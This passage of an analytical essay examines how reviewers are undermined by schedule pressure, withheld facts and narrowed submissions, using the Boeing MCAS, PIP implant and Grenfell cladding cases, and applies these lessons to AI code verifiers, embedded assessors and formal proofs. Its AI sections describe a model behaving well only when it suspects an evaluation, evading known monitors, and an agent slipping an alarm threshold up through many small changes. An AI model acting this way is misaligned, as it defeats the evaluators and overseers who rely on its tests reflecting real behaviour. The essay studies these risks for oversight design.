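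An FAA audit earlier that year shows how the pressure can affect inspection. One mechanic reported a wrong reference in the assembly instructions and was told nobody had time to correct it. Another couldn't take a required measurement because of the floor layout, but marked the step complete since someone would check the door again later. If the later inspector relies on the earlier check, nobody takes the measurement.

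In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA did not state whether the member gave in. This is clearer evidence than a survey because the FAA identified a particular aircraft, the member's finding and the reason for the pressure. The total also covers hundreds of quality violations, so we cannot tell from it how much the FAA would fine Boeing for the interference alone.

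### A company that doubled its output

AI can create similar schedule pressure in software by helping engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year.

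The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 in early 2025. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He et al. estimate that AI raised output by about half. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

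Reviewers had to handle the extra code whatever its cause. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39 percent | 21 percent |
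| An automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

Because the total also grew, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. That is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the remaining changes quickly. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through based on an AI review and automatic approval.

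The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one nevertheless fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and they support the view that many of the lost human reviews had added little.

Reverts are a coarse measure, however, because somebody has to notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change. The study by He and colleagues had no data on undetected defects or failures in service. The company could not detect a problem from its target either, because a merged change counts the same whether its review was lenient or careful.

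Human review is also declining in open-source AI research software, where no manager sets a target for everyone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since early 2024. Changes with traces of AI authorship were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a formal review from another person. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people more than a general trust in AI-written code. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI.

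### Whether fast verifiers remove the pressure

An AI verifier can review a change within minutes at any hour, which solves the problem for some faults. In the twelve-week example, a failed test was expensive because the repair and the second test took two weeks. If models could do both in a day, a failure would cost about $140,000 instead of $2 million. The developer would then gain from a doubtful pass only if the chance of a fault was below about 1.4 percent.

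Models speed up reading code, running tests and repairing simple faults. People still have to settle disputed warnings, decide what the specification should have required and judge whether a borderline safety result is acceptable. If fixing a problem requires training the model further, the developer has to wait for the training and then repeat the evaluations.

Suppose a reviewer spends 50 minutes reading each change and 10 minutes deciding whether to approve it. If an AI verifier takes over the reading, the reviewer can handle six times as many changes. But if AI also helps authors write six times as many, the queue returns, and the reviewer is as busy as before but responsible for six times as much code, none of which they have read.

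The evidence so far suggests that people remain the bottleneck. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after a person first reviewed them. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so repairs are unlikely to explain the delay. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code. The interviews suggested that people may turn to AI review because they are overloaded, so the study can't show how they would have managed without it. One interviewee checked AI comments by opening the code they referred to and forming an independent opinion, which is sensible but takes time.

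A deadline can also weaken the AI verifier. The model earns no bonus for on-time delivery, but a developer in a hurry can give it less computation for each review, and OpenAI's reviewer missed more faults when it had less computation.

Safety evaluations of new models are probably more exposed to schedule pressure than everyday code review. Like Daihatsu's crash tests, they come late, because the developer can complete them only once the model is finished. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These intervals of two or three months do not show how long it tested each model, since it can develop several at once. But a developer that releases models this often may be tempted to reuse results from an earlier version, arguing that little has changed. Daihatsu's staff reasoned similarly when they submitted results from the other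 side of the car.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. They advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, which is easier to do impartially before a release is late. A developer could also postpone the release by a week for every week the design overruns. In the twelve-week example, the reviewers would get back their time for a repair and a second test, and the developer would pay $3 million for the delay.

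## Information asymmetry between developer and reviewer

The developer largely controls what the reviewer can see. It decides which documents to hand over, when the reviewer may visit and who will explain the design. It also knows far more about its product than an outsider can learn in a few days. A reviewer that gets nearly all its information from the developer may end up repeating the developer's account in its findings, even if nobody hurries it or rewards it for being lenient.

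A surveyor checking a house for a buyer can miss a problem in three ways. The seller may paint over a damp patch, so the damp is a withheld fact. The surveyor may never open the loft hatch, although the seller would have allowed it, so a rotten beam there is an unsought fact. Or the surveyor may see a crack in the wall but lack the expertise to recognise that the house is sinking.

Each gap needs a different remedy. Reviewers can uncover withheld facts if they have legal powers, arrive unannounced or consult someone other than the developer. If reviewers aren't looking for certain facts, an authority has to require the check or penalise those who skip it. Only training or different reviewers will supply missing expertise. More access, which people worried about weak review often ask for, does little for a reviewer that doesn't use the access it already has.

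### How PIP hid its gel

PIP, the French breast implant maker, hired TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. From 2004, when European rules moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design. It never tested the implants themselves. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) maintains that the rules for this type of device called for certifying the quality system instead.

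The approved design used a medical gel from one supplier, NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with its own gel. The industrial silicone in it cost about a seventh as much as medical silicone, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach. Two months after the last visit, French government inspectors found the unapproved gel during a two-day inspection.

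TÜV Rheinland announced its visits to PIP in advance. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. They also deleted records of its purchase from the company's computers. The design file, production instructions and batch records that PIP gave the auditors all described the approved gel.

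If staff can always hide the gel when they know the date, reviewers are no more likely to find it in thirteen announced visits than in one. If each unannounced visit instead gave reviewers a 50 percent chance of finding it, three such visits would give them an 88 percent chance of exposing the fraud.

The auditors could also have noticed from the paperwork alone that something was wrong, because PIP never falsified its records of NuSil purchases. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants of the approved model. Auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits between November 2004 and February 2009, and some of them told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

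The check they needed is simple arithmetic. An honest manufacturer's records should satisfy

*opening stock* + *purchases* − *closing stock* ≥ *implants made* × *gel per implant*

If an implant holds 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes. With no gel purchases in 2004, PIP would have needed at least six tonnes in stock at the start of the year. An auditor who doubted this could have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered, and PIP could not have altered NuSil's answer.

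The developer withheld its use of industrial gel, while the reviewer did not look for the gap in its NuSil purchases. Expertise mattered less, although an auditor of procedures probably couldn't distinguish two silicone gels by sight and would have needed a laboratory.

### What the courts decided

A commercial court in Toulon first held TÜV Rheinland liable in November 2013. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the judges objected that TÜV Rheinland had never made an unannounced visit to PIP or compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it produced. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that an appeal court overturned this decision in July 2015 and found that TÜV Rheinland had fulfilled its obligations.

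German courts had meanwhile rejected a claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient with PIP implants. The appeal court considered regular announced visits sufficient when nothing suggested improper production. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what European law required of a certifier.

The EU court ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*). But they had to stay alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that certifiers are there to protect patients, though it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them.

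Palmer and Campbell call this duty "somewhat circular" because the certifier itself still judges which steps are necessary. The rule may also require less of a certifier that investigates less, since one that never studies the purchase records will find no warning signs in them.

National courts then reached different conclusions. The German Federal Court ruled for TÜV Rheinland in June 2017. According to TÜV Rheinland, German courts had dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions by November 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected lawsuits.

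France's Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision in October 2018. The law firm Jones Day (2019) explains that the auditors had said they checked PIP's raw material records, so they should have noticed the mismatch and investigated further. This reasoning partly resolves the circularity, because a certifier that checks the records becomes responsible for noticing what is in them, but on its own it could encourage certifiers to check fewer records.

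Three French appeal courts disagreed in 2021:

- In January, the court in Versailles cleared TÜV Rheinland. It found that the company had known of nothing to suggest that the implants did not comply, and could not be blamed for making no unannounced visits.
- In February, the court in Aix-en-Provence held it liable. The judges reasoned that certifiers of a product already under suspicion had to verify where the raw materials came from, including by examining the manufacturer's stock accounts. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) says that it accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each.
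- In May, the court in Paris held it liable only from September 2006, when in the judges' view some evidence could have led it to do more. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) disputes even this partial liability.

The Cour de cassation ruled on all three in May 2023. It threw out the Versailles decision and the Paris court's start date, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. It upheld the finding from Aix-en-Provence that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. But it found that the Aix judges had contradicted themselves by holding the company responsible for certificates from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought an audit in November 2004 should have caught it.

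All these cases then went to the appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties can appeal again. The latest rulings listed in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) are from January and June 2024, when the Cour de cassation held that the certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

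### TÜV Rheinland's defence

TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it, as well as patients and health authorities, and that tracking down fraud was not its job. In 2013, a criminal court in Marseille convicted PIP managers of fraud against TÜV Rheinland, and the finding became final in 2018, according to the company's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

The company also argued before the Cour de cassation that comparing gel orders with implant numbers would have been difficult, because auditors would have had to pick out orders for one gel among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It added that none of the alleged warning signs concerned the gel. Citing a report by French health authorities, it said that about 0.04 percent of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and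 2007, a rate similar to other makers', and that the rate rose only in late 2009.

Some of this is persuasive. Everyone now knows which record to check, but an auditor in 2004 faced a long list of materials and had no particular reason to suspect the gel. Old stock could also explain one year of low purchases. It is a poor explanation for a year with no purchases, after they had already fallen sharply, and an auditor could have tested it with one enquiry to the supplier.

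The criminal and civil rulings are compatible, because the victim of a fraud can also be careless. The French judges found that the auditors lacked vigilance but did not accuse them of knowing about the gel. The PIP case is therefore better evidence of a developer fooling a negligent reviewer than of capture.

However, negligence that always helps the client can be a symptom of capture. Announced visits cost the certifier less and are more comfortable for the manufacturer that pays it. Showing that these incentives influenced TÜV Rheinland would require comparing its audits of PIP with its audits of less valuable clients, or with the work of certifiers that the manufacturer had not chosen. If certifiers everywhere announced their visits and left gel quantities unchecked, the leniency came from the trade's rules and customs, and PIP needed no special influence to benefit. CMS notes that in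 September 2013 the European Commission introduced measures under which certifiers would inspect without notice and check samples.

### What an AI verifier can see

An AI verifier can examine only what the developer's software passes to it or lets it open. For a code review, this is usually the code, the review instructions and perhaps some logs. Even a verifier with access to the whole project, like OpenAI's, lacks facts that are not in the files.

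A reviewer may not know what the code is supposed to do. Suppose an agent writes code that deletes customers' records after 30 days. The code may do this perfectly, but whether 30 days is right depends on what the company promised its customers, perhaps in a contract that nobody gave the reviewer. A written specification helps only if whoever wrote it knew about the promise.

The verifier may also be unaware of abandoned versions. Suppose a faulty program has a 5 percent chance of passing an unreliable test. If an agent makes 20 attempts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. A verifier that receives only the successful log will take it as good evidence, whereas the full history would show 19 failures and one lucky pass. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, because keeping the version that works is normal practice in programming.

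The verifier may also know little about the conditions the program will run under. A program that handles a thousand records in a test may fail with ten million, or on a server with different settings. Monitoring the program in use will reveal more about these conditions, but by then the program can already cause harm.

All three are withheld facts, although the developer may not have thought to include them. AI verifiers also fail to look for some facts, for example when the developer allows them too little computation to open every relevant file. They also lack expertise in software libraries that have changed since their training.

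A verifier that starts each review in a new conversation has another weakness: it knows about earlier reviews only if the developer supplies them. If an agent raises a safety alarm's threshold by 2 percent in each of 30 separate changes, each change looks trivial, but together they raise the threshold by 81 percent. The shortage of NuSil gel similarly became obvious only when somebody compared purchases with production over a whole year.

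In other respects, AI verifiers are better placed than TÜV Rheinland was. A model can quickly pick out the orders for one gel from years of accounts, which would be tedious for a person. A developer can have a model read every log, so facts that nobody thought to look for should become much easier to find. The developer can also have the verifier collect logs directly from the computer that ran the tests, rather than rely on the agent to select or summarize them, which is equivalent to asking NuSil about deliveries. This works only if the agent cannot alter the logs and the developer keeps those from failed attempts.

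### Tests that a model recognises

PIP's staff hid the gel when they knew auditors were coming, and a model that recognises a test could likewise behave well only during it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as it should.

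A model may consider that it is being tested without being sure of it, and it may suspect a test without changing what it does. The figure also doesn't show how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If it is equally suspicious in both settings, its behaviour in tests may still be a fair guide to its behaviour in use.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.4 percent of them. The true rate in use depends on how often it wrongly suspects that real work is a test:

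| Share of real tasks the model suspects are tests | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent | 1 |
| 90 percent | 0.4 percent | 1 percent | 2.5 |
| 10 percent | 0.4 percent | 9 percent | 22.5 |

A model's ability to tell tests from real work is what makes the tests misleading. Like the Gujarat auditors facing backchecks, a model that can't tell when it is being tested has a reason to behave well throughout, if it cares about the result. Evaluators can therefore gain more by making tests indistinguishable from real work than by persuading a model that nobody is testing it.

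The comparison with announced visits fails in two ways. PIP's staff knew when an audit was coming, whereas a model has to infer that it is being tested from clues such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat. More importantly, PIP's managers ran the fraud, but a model could hide its behaviour from its own developer as well as from everyone else.

The developer may still have mixed feelings about fixing the problem. It wants to know if its model is dangerous, but a more realistic test costs more to build and is more likely to produce a result that delays the release. Evaluators can reduce the clues that a model is being tested by building tests from records of real tasks, but then they have to protect the privacy of the people in those records.

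Reviewers can also rely less on tests. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a report based on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model that can tell when it is being tested mainly undermines the audits. Monitoring covers real work, so the model has no artificial setting to recognise, although it may try to evade a monitor it knows about.

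### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside assessors of AI companies mostly worked from material the companies had prepared for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine people's work or decisions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and other materials. METR commented on the redactions Anthropic proposed for the public version. It judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

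In May, METR reviewed a section on the risks of automating research in another Anthropic report. It published its original review along with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) also promised to update its review again if the new public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Readers of such a review learn whether the public report fairly reflects the private one, but less about whether the private one is complete, since Anthropic wrote it.

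The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, acknowledges similar limits. Documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, which may not be how they work in practice. An assessor who reviews only the design of a test cannot catch mistakes in running it. Repeating a test often reveals errors in the original or biases in how the company scored it, but the assessor may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often difficult to obtain. Companies may also be unwilling to reveal trade secrets or sensitive capabilities.

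Placing assessors inside the company could overcome some of these limits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

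OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

These arrangements help most with facts the developer withholds. An assessor with an employee's access can come across an abandoned test or an internal disagreement that nobody would have put in a report for outsiders. The agreed scopes at OpenAI could limit what an assessor sees. If a scope covers how the company tests a model for deception but not how it trains the model, the assessor may never learn that training rewarded the model for passing those tests.

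Access helps less with facts the assessors don't think to look for. Anthropic's main internal platform had about 5,000 AI agents for each of the six METR staff, who could examine only a tiny sample of the work in person. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had access to the purchase records and still missed the shortage. An assessor's report is therefore more informative if it lists what the assessor did and did not check.

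OpenAI's use of four organisations with different specialities should help with expertise. Goodfire, for example, studies what happens inside a model, which may reveal things that behavioural tests would miss. But none of the four will necessarily understand every field in which a model could be dangerous, such as the biology of a new pathogen.

Redaction leaves a report's readers knowing less than the assessors who wrote it. It can be legitimate, for example when a detail would help someone attack the company's systems. But METR's October report on Anthropic was so heavily redacted that readers have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check it. Because METR has seen both versions, it can reduce the problem by stating whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

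Delay matters most when the findings bear on a release. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, and an assessor finds a serious weakness in one a week after its release. The assessor can warn the developer at once. But if publication takes three months, customers and authorities that rely on the published report will learn of the weakness only after the next model has replaced the flawed one, too late to act on it.

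Assessors who work alongside a company's staff for months also risk what the Grenfell inquiry called undue familiarity. The company could rotate them, but each rotation would lose some of what they have learned. Or colleagues who have never worked inside the company could repeat part of the assessors' work from the original records.

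## Quiet narrowing of what is submitted for review

The scope of submission is the set of components, versions, claims and data that the developer submits to the reviewer. Quiet narrowing happens when buyers or authorities later rely on more than this scope covers and nobody points out the difference. The reviewer can then mislead them even with full access and plenty of time. A narrowed submission can consist entirely of true statements, whereas PIP needed false papers to get its gel past the auditors.

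Suppose a company wants a certificate that its folding ladder can carry 150 kilograms. It could narrow the submission in five ways:

- It leaves out a component, submitting the rungs and rails but not the hinge.
- It describes a new function as an old one. The hinge now locks automatically, but the company calls it a revision of the previous hinge, so the laboratory sees no need for a new test.
- It has the laboratory test a favourable version. The company sells steel and aluminium ladders and sends in a steel one.
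- It changes the product after the test, making the rails thinner but keeping the certificate.
- It stretches the claim past the evidence. The ladder passed on a level concrete floor, and the advertisement calls it safe on any surface.

All tests are narrower than their users would like, since nobody can try every ladder on every floor. This does little harm if the certificate states the test's limits and buyers read them. It becomes dangerous when the limits don't reach the buyer and the developer, who knows them, gains by keeping quiet.

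### Arconic's two kinds of panel

Builders could either rivet Arconic's flat cladding panels to a frame or have a fabricator fold them into shallow trays that hung on hidden rails. Grenfell Tower was clad with these trays, which are called cassettes.

In December 2004 a French laboratory tested Arconic's panels in both riveted and cassette form. The riveted panels achieved class B under the European system. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were releasing heat at more than 400 kilowatts, and the cassettes received no class. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, Arconic's staff dismissed this as a rogue result but did not repeat the test. They continued to tell customers that the panels were class B regardless of how builders attached them.

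The inquiry traced how the cassette result was left out of the British certificate. The British Board of Agrément's application form asked for data from the previous three years, which included both the cassette and riveted tests. Arconic listed only tests on a different, fire-retardant panel. A handwritten change to the March 2007 contract described the product as cladding "panels" instead of a cladding "system", in line with an agreement that the certificate would not specify a method of fixing. When the board asked in May for fire data on the standard panel, Arconic sent the riveted result and called it the certificate for the product. The certificate the board issued in January 2008 covered both the riveted and cassette forms without distinguishing between them.

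The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette test, which its contract required it to disclose. Claude Wehrle, the Arconic employee who handled the application, declined to give evidence in person, so the inquiry relied on documents and a written statement. Even the riveted result may have overstated the product's performance, because Wehrle wrote to colleagues in 2016 that Arconic had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass.

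Arconic argued that designers were responsible for making sure the panels suited their building. The inquiry partly agreed, but designers could not account for a test result that Arconic had kept from them.

Arconic was dishonest, and the board, which depended on manufacturers for its fees, was careless. The laboratory had limited class B to the riveted form, but the board applied it to both forms. One of the board's managers told the inquiry that the client determined what the board would assess, and that the board resisted only if it had good reason. A certifier with this policy can serve the developer even when its assessments are all correct, because the developer chooses what it assesses.

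Some limits did reach the certificate but were not followed. The board meant it to cover only three colours and finishes, because it understood that colour could affect how a panel burns. Arconic used the certificate to sell every colour, including the two used on Grenfell Tower. Apps, in *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*, a summary of the inquiry's evidence for the magazine Inside Housing, reports that Arconic downgraded both forms of the panel to class E in early 2014 after further tests. That April, its British saleswoman still sent the 2008 certificate to the refurbishment team. The board did not learn of the cassette test until November 2018, when it read an expert's report to the inquiry.

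### Celotex and Kingspan

Official guidance generally ruled out combustible insulation on buildings taller than 18 metres, but manufacturers could still qualify it through a fire test. They could build a large section of wall, set fire to it and measure whether the fire spread too far. A pass counted only for that wall design, down to the type of rivet and the gaps between panels.

Apps describes how Celotex used this route. Its first wall failed in February 2014 when the cement-fibre cladding cracked and flames got behind it. In May, Celotex tried again with thicker cladding, narrower ventilation gaps and, in two places, extra fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards. The second wall passed. Neither Celotex's marketing nor BRE's official report mentioned the boards, although a photograph in the report clearly showed them.

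Jonathan Roper, the Celotex product manager who led the work, accepted at the inquiry that the omission from the marketing was "dishonest". Celotex's witnesses claimed that BRE's burn hall manager had known about the boards, which he denied.

After the Grenfell fire, Celotex repeated the test without the boards and passed. This suggests the boards may not have been decisive, but nobody had that evidence in 2014. Either result applied only to the wall tested, which had different cladding from Grenfell Tower's. Celotex nevertheless advertised the insulation itself as suitable for tall buildings. Local Authority Building Control, a group representing council building inspectors, certified it as acceptable above 18 metres. The inspector who approved it for Grenfell Tower had seen that certificate.

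Kingspan made about 5 percent of the tower's insulation, a foam board called K15, and learned only after the fire that builders had used it there. In May 2005, Kingspan had passed a wall test with K15 behind cement boards that no builder would put on the outside of a real tower. The boards were meant to represent any cladding that does not burn, and Kingspan hoped that BRE would extend the result to other walls, but BRE never did. In January 2008, a Kingspan employee told his managers that BRE was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested", but the company kept promoting K15 for tall buildings in general.

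By then Kingspan was also selling a different K15, having changed the chemicals that make the foam expand and added perforations to the foil facing in 2006. A wall with the new foam failed drastically in a 2007 test, which an internal report described as a "raging inferno". Kingspan kept this result secret and relied on the 2005 test for more than a decade. It has since withdrawn the 2005 test as unrepresentative of what it was selling, and emphasises that the new K15 has passed several other tests since the fire.

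Kingspan also advertised K15 as Class 0, a British rating for how a product's surface behaves in a fire. The inquiry heard that the company had obtained the rating by removing the foil facing and testing it alone. One of the tests for Class 0 requires the complete product, because the material underneath can affect how the surface burns.

The claims grew stronger as one certifier relied on another, and within four years a test of one unrealistic wall had led to a false statement about K15. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément certified that K15 would not contribute to the development stages of a fire, a claim its witnesses later accepted it could not support. In 2009 Local Authority Building Control certified that K15 could count as a material of limited combustibility, a standard it had never met. The man who wrote the second certificate told the inquiry that Kingspan and the first certificate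 had misled him.

The inquiry called part of Kingspan's marketing a "cynical misrepresentation" and found that a senior manager had knowingly approved false claims. Changing the foam was an ordinary business decision, but Kingspan was dishonest in continuing to use the old foam's test to sell the new foam after the new foam had failed.

### How MCAS went through certification

Boeing's conduct over MCAS is harder to judge, because Boeing gave the FAA a good deal of accurate information about it. At a meeting in May 2013, Boeing employees came up with the plan to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system. They kept the name MCAS for internal use. According to company records obtained by the House Transportation Committee, they were concerned that every new buzzword cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training.

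The committee conceded that the description was technically correct. Boeing also pointed out that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators by name and had expressly called it new. But MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, for a new purpose, which was to change how heavy the controls felt rather than to trim the plane.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's engineers had fully understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that works through a particular certification problem. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The certification produced 88 issue papers, but none specifically addressed MCAS.

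Boeing had already put a function called MCAS on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The tanker's version had more safeguards: it used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version had none of these safeguards, and pilots had to follow a separate procedure to stop it. Boeing had also considered a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, but dropped it because the existing speed trim light would cover the failure.

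Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. In the original design, each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not cover the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the wider range, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. Both accounts could be true, since some FAA staff may have known about the change while others assessed the plane from documents that left it out. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that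 the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If a developer spreads the facts among different offices and nobody puts them together, the regulator may understand little more than if it had never received them.

Boeing also removed MCAS from the material for pilots. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He described MCAS in the email as operating far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether Forkner did.

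Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the 737 MAX without simulator training. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, a simulator requirement could have cost the company up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Muilenburg, the chief executive, gave a different reason, saying that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the plane, not every detail of its systems. This is sensible, but the Indonesian investigators noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

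In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported how two pilots had responded to an unexpected MCAS activation in simulator tests. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the failure "catastrophic", the worst category in a safety assessment. The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that category, since not every pilot would react quickly enough, but Boeing settled on the next one down, "hazardous". Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not lead to a catastrophic outcome, so the higher category would have been hard to reconcile with a design that relied on one sensor.

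Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and CBS News reports that the agency did not require Boeing to disclose it.

One slow pilot out of two cannot show how common slow responses are, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. If one pilot in twenty were slow, Boeing would have needed to test 59 for a 95 percent chance of finding a slow one. The tests were also easier than a real failure. A faulty sensor could set off several cockpit warnings as well as MCAS, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of these at once.

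The committee's staff could not easily tell whether Boeing meant to deceive or showed poor judgement when it left MCAS out of the manuals and did not share the simulator result. Boeing's intent is clearer in the 2013 plan, because the minutes show that the employees chose their description at least partly to avoid scrutiny.

### A payment program with a missing clause

A proof checker confirms that a program satisfies a specification, so a developer can narrow the review by narrowing the specification. Suppose an AI developer asks a model to write and verify a program that moves money between accounts. Each request names a caller, a source account, a destination account and an amount. If *b*(*a*) is the balance of account *a* before a request and *b*′(*a*) is the balance afterwards, the model might write this specification:

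sum of *b*′(*a*) over all accounts = sum of *b*(*a*) over all accounts

In other words, the program never creates or destroys money. The model then writes this program:

```
pay(caller, source, destination, amount):
    if 0 <= amount <= balance[source]:
        balance[source] = balance[source] - amount
        balance[destination] = balance[destination] + amount
```

The proof is easy. The program subtracts an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another, so the total stays the same. The proof checker correctly accepts the proof.

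But the program never checks who the caller is. Suppose Alice has $100, Bob has $50 and Mallory has nothing. Mallory asks the program to move $100 from Alice's account to Mallory's, and it does. The total was $150 before the theft and is still $150 afterwards.

The specification is missing this clause:

for every account *a*, if *b*′(*a*) < *b*(*a*), then the caller is the owner of *a*

Under this clause, only the owner of an account may reduce its balance. Mallory's theft is a counterexample, so nobody can prove that the program satisfies the new specification. The developer has to add a check that the caller owns the source account.

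Even the two clauses together are too weak. A program that ignores every request satisfies both. So does a program that sends Mallory the money Alice meant for Bob, because Alice was the caller and the total has not changed. The specification should state exactly what a payment does. If the owner of the source account requests a payment to another account and has enough money, the source balance falls by the amount, the destination balance rises by the same amount, and no other balance changes. Any other request changes nothing. A program that meets this specification also satisfies the first two clauses.

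Nobody in this example needs to be dishonest. Preserving the total is an obvious property and easy to prove. The developer could then truthfully advertise its payment program as formally verified, and customers would assume that nobody else could withdraw their money.

### Proofs that cover less than they appear to

Even with a good specification, the author of a proof can weaken the proof by adding assumptions. If the proof assumes that every request comes from the owner of the source account, the original program satisfies the ownership clause without checking who sent the request. This may be reasonable if another part of the system rejects requests from anyone else, but somebody has to confirm that it does.

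A proof can also have preconditions, which limit the requests it covers. A sensible precondition is that the amount must not exceed the source balance. Suppose the author mistakenly adds a second precondition that the amount must be greater than the source balance. No request can meet both, so the proof covers no requests, and even a program that emptied every account would pass. Logicians call a statement that covers no cases vacuously true. A reviewer can catch the mistake by asking for one example of a request that meets all the preconditions.

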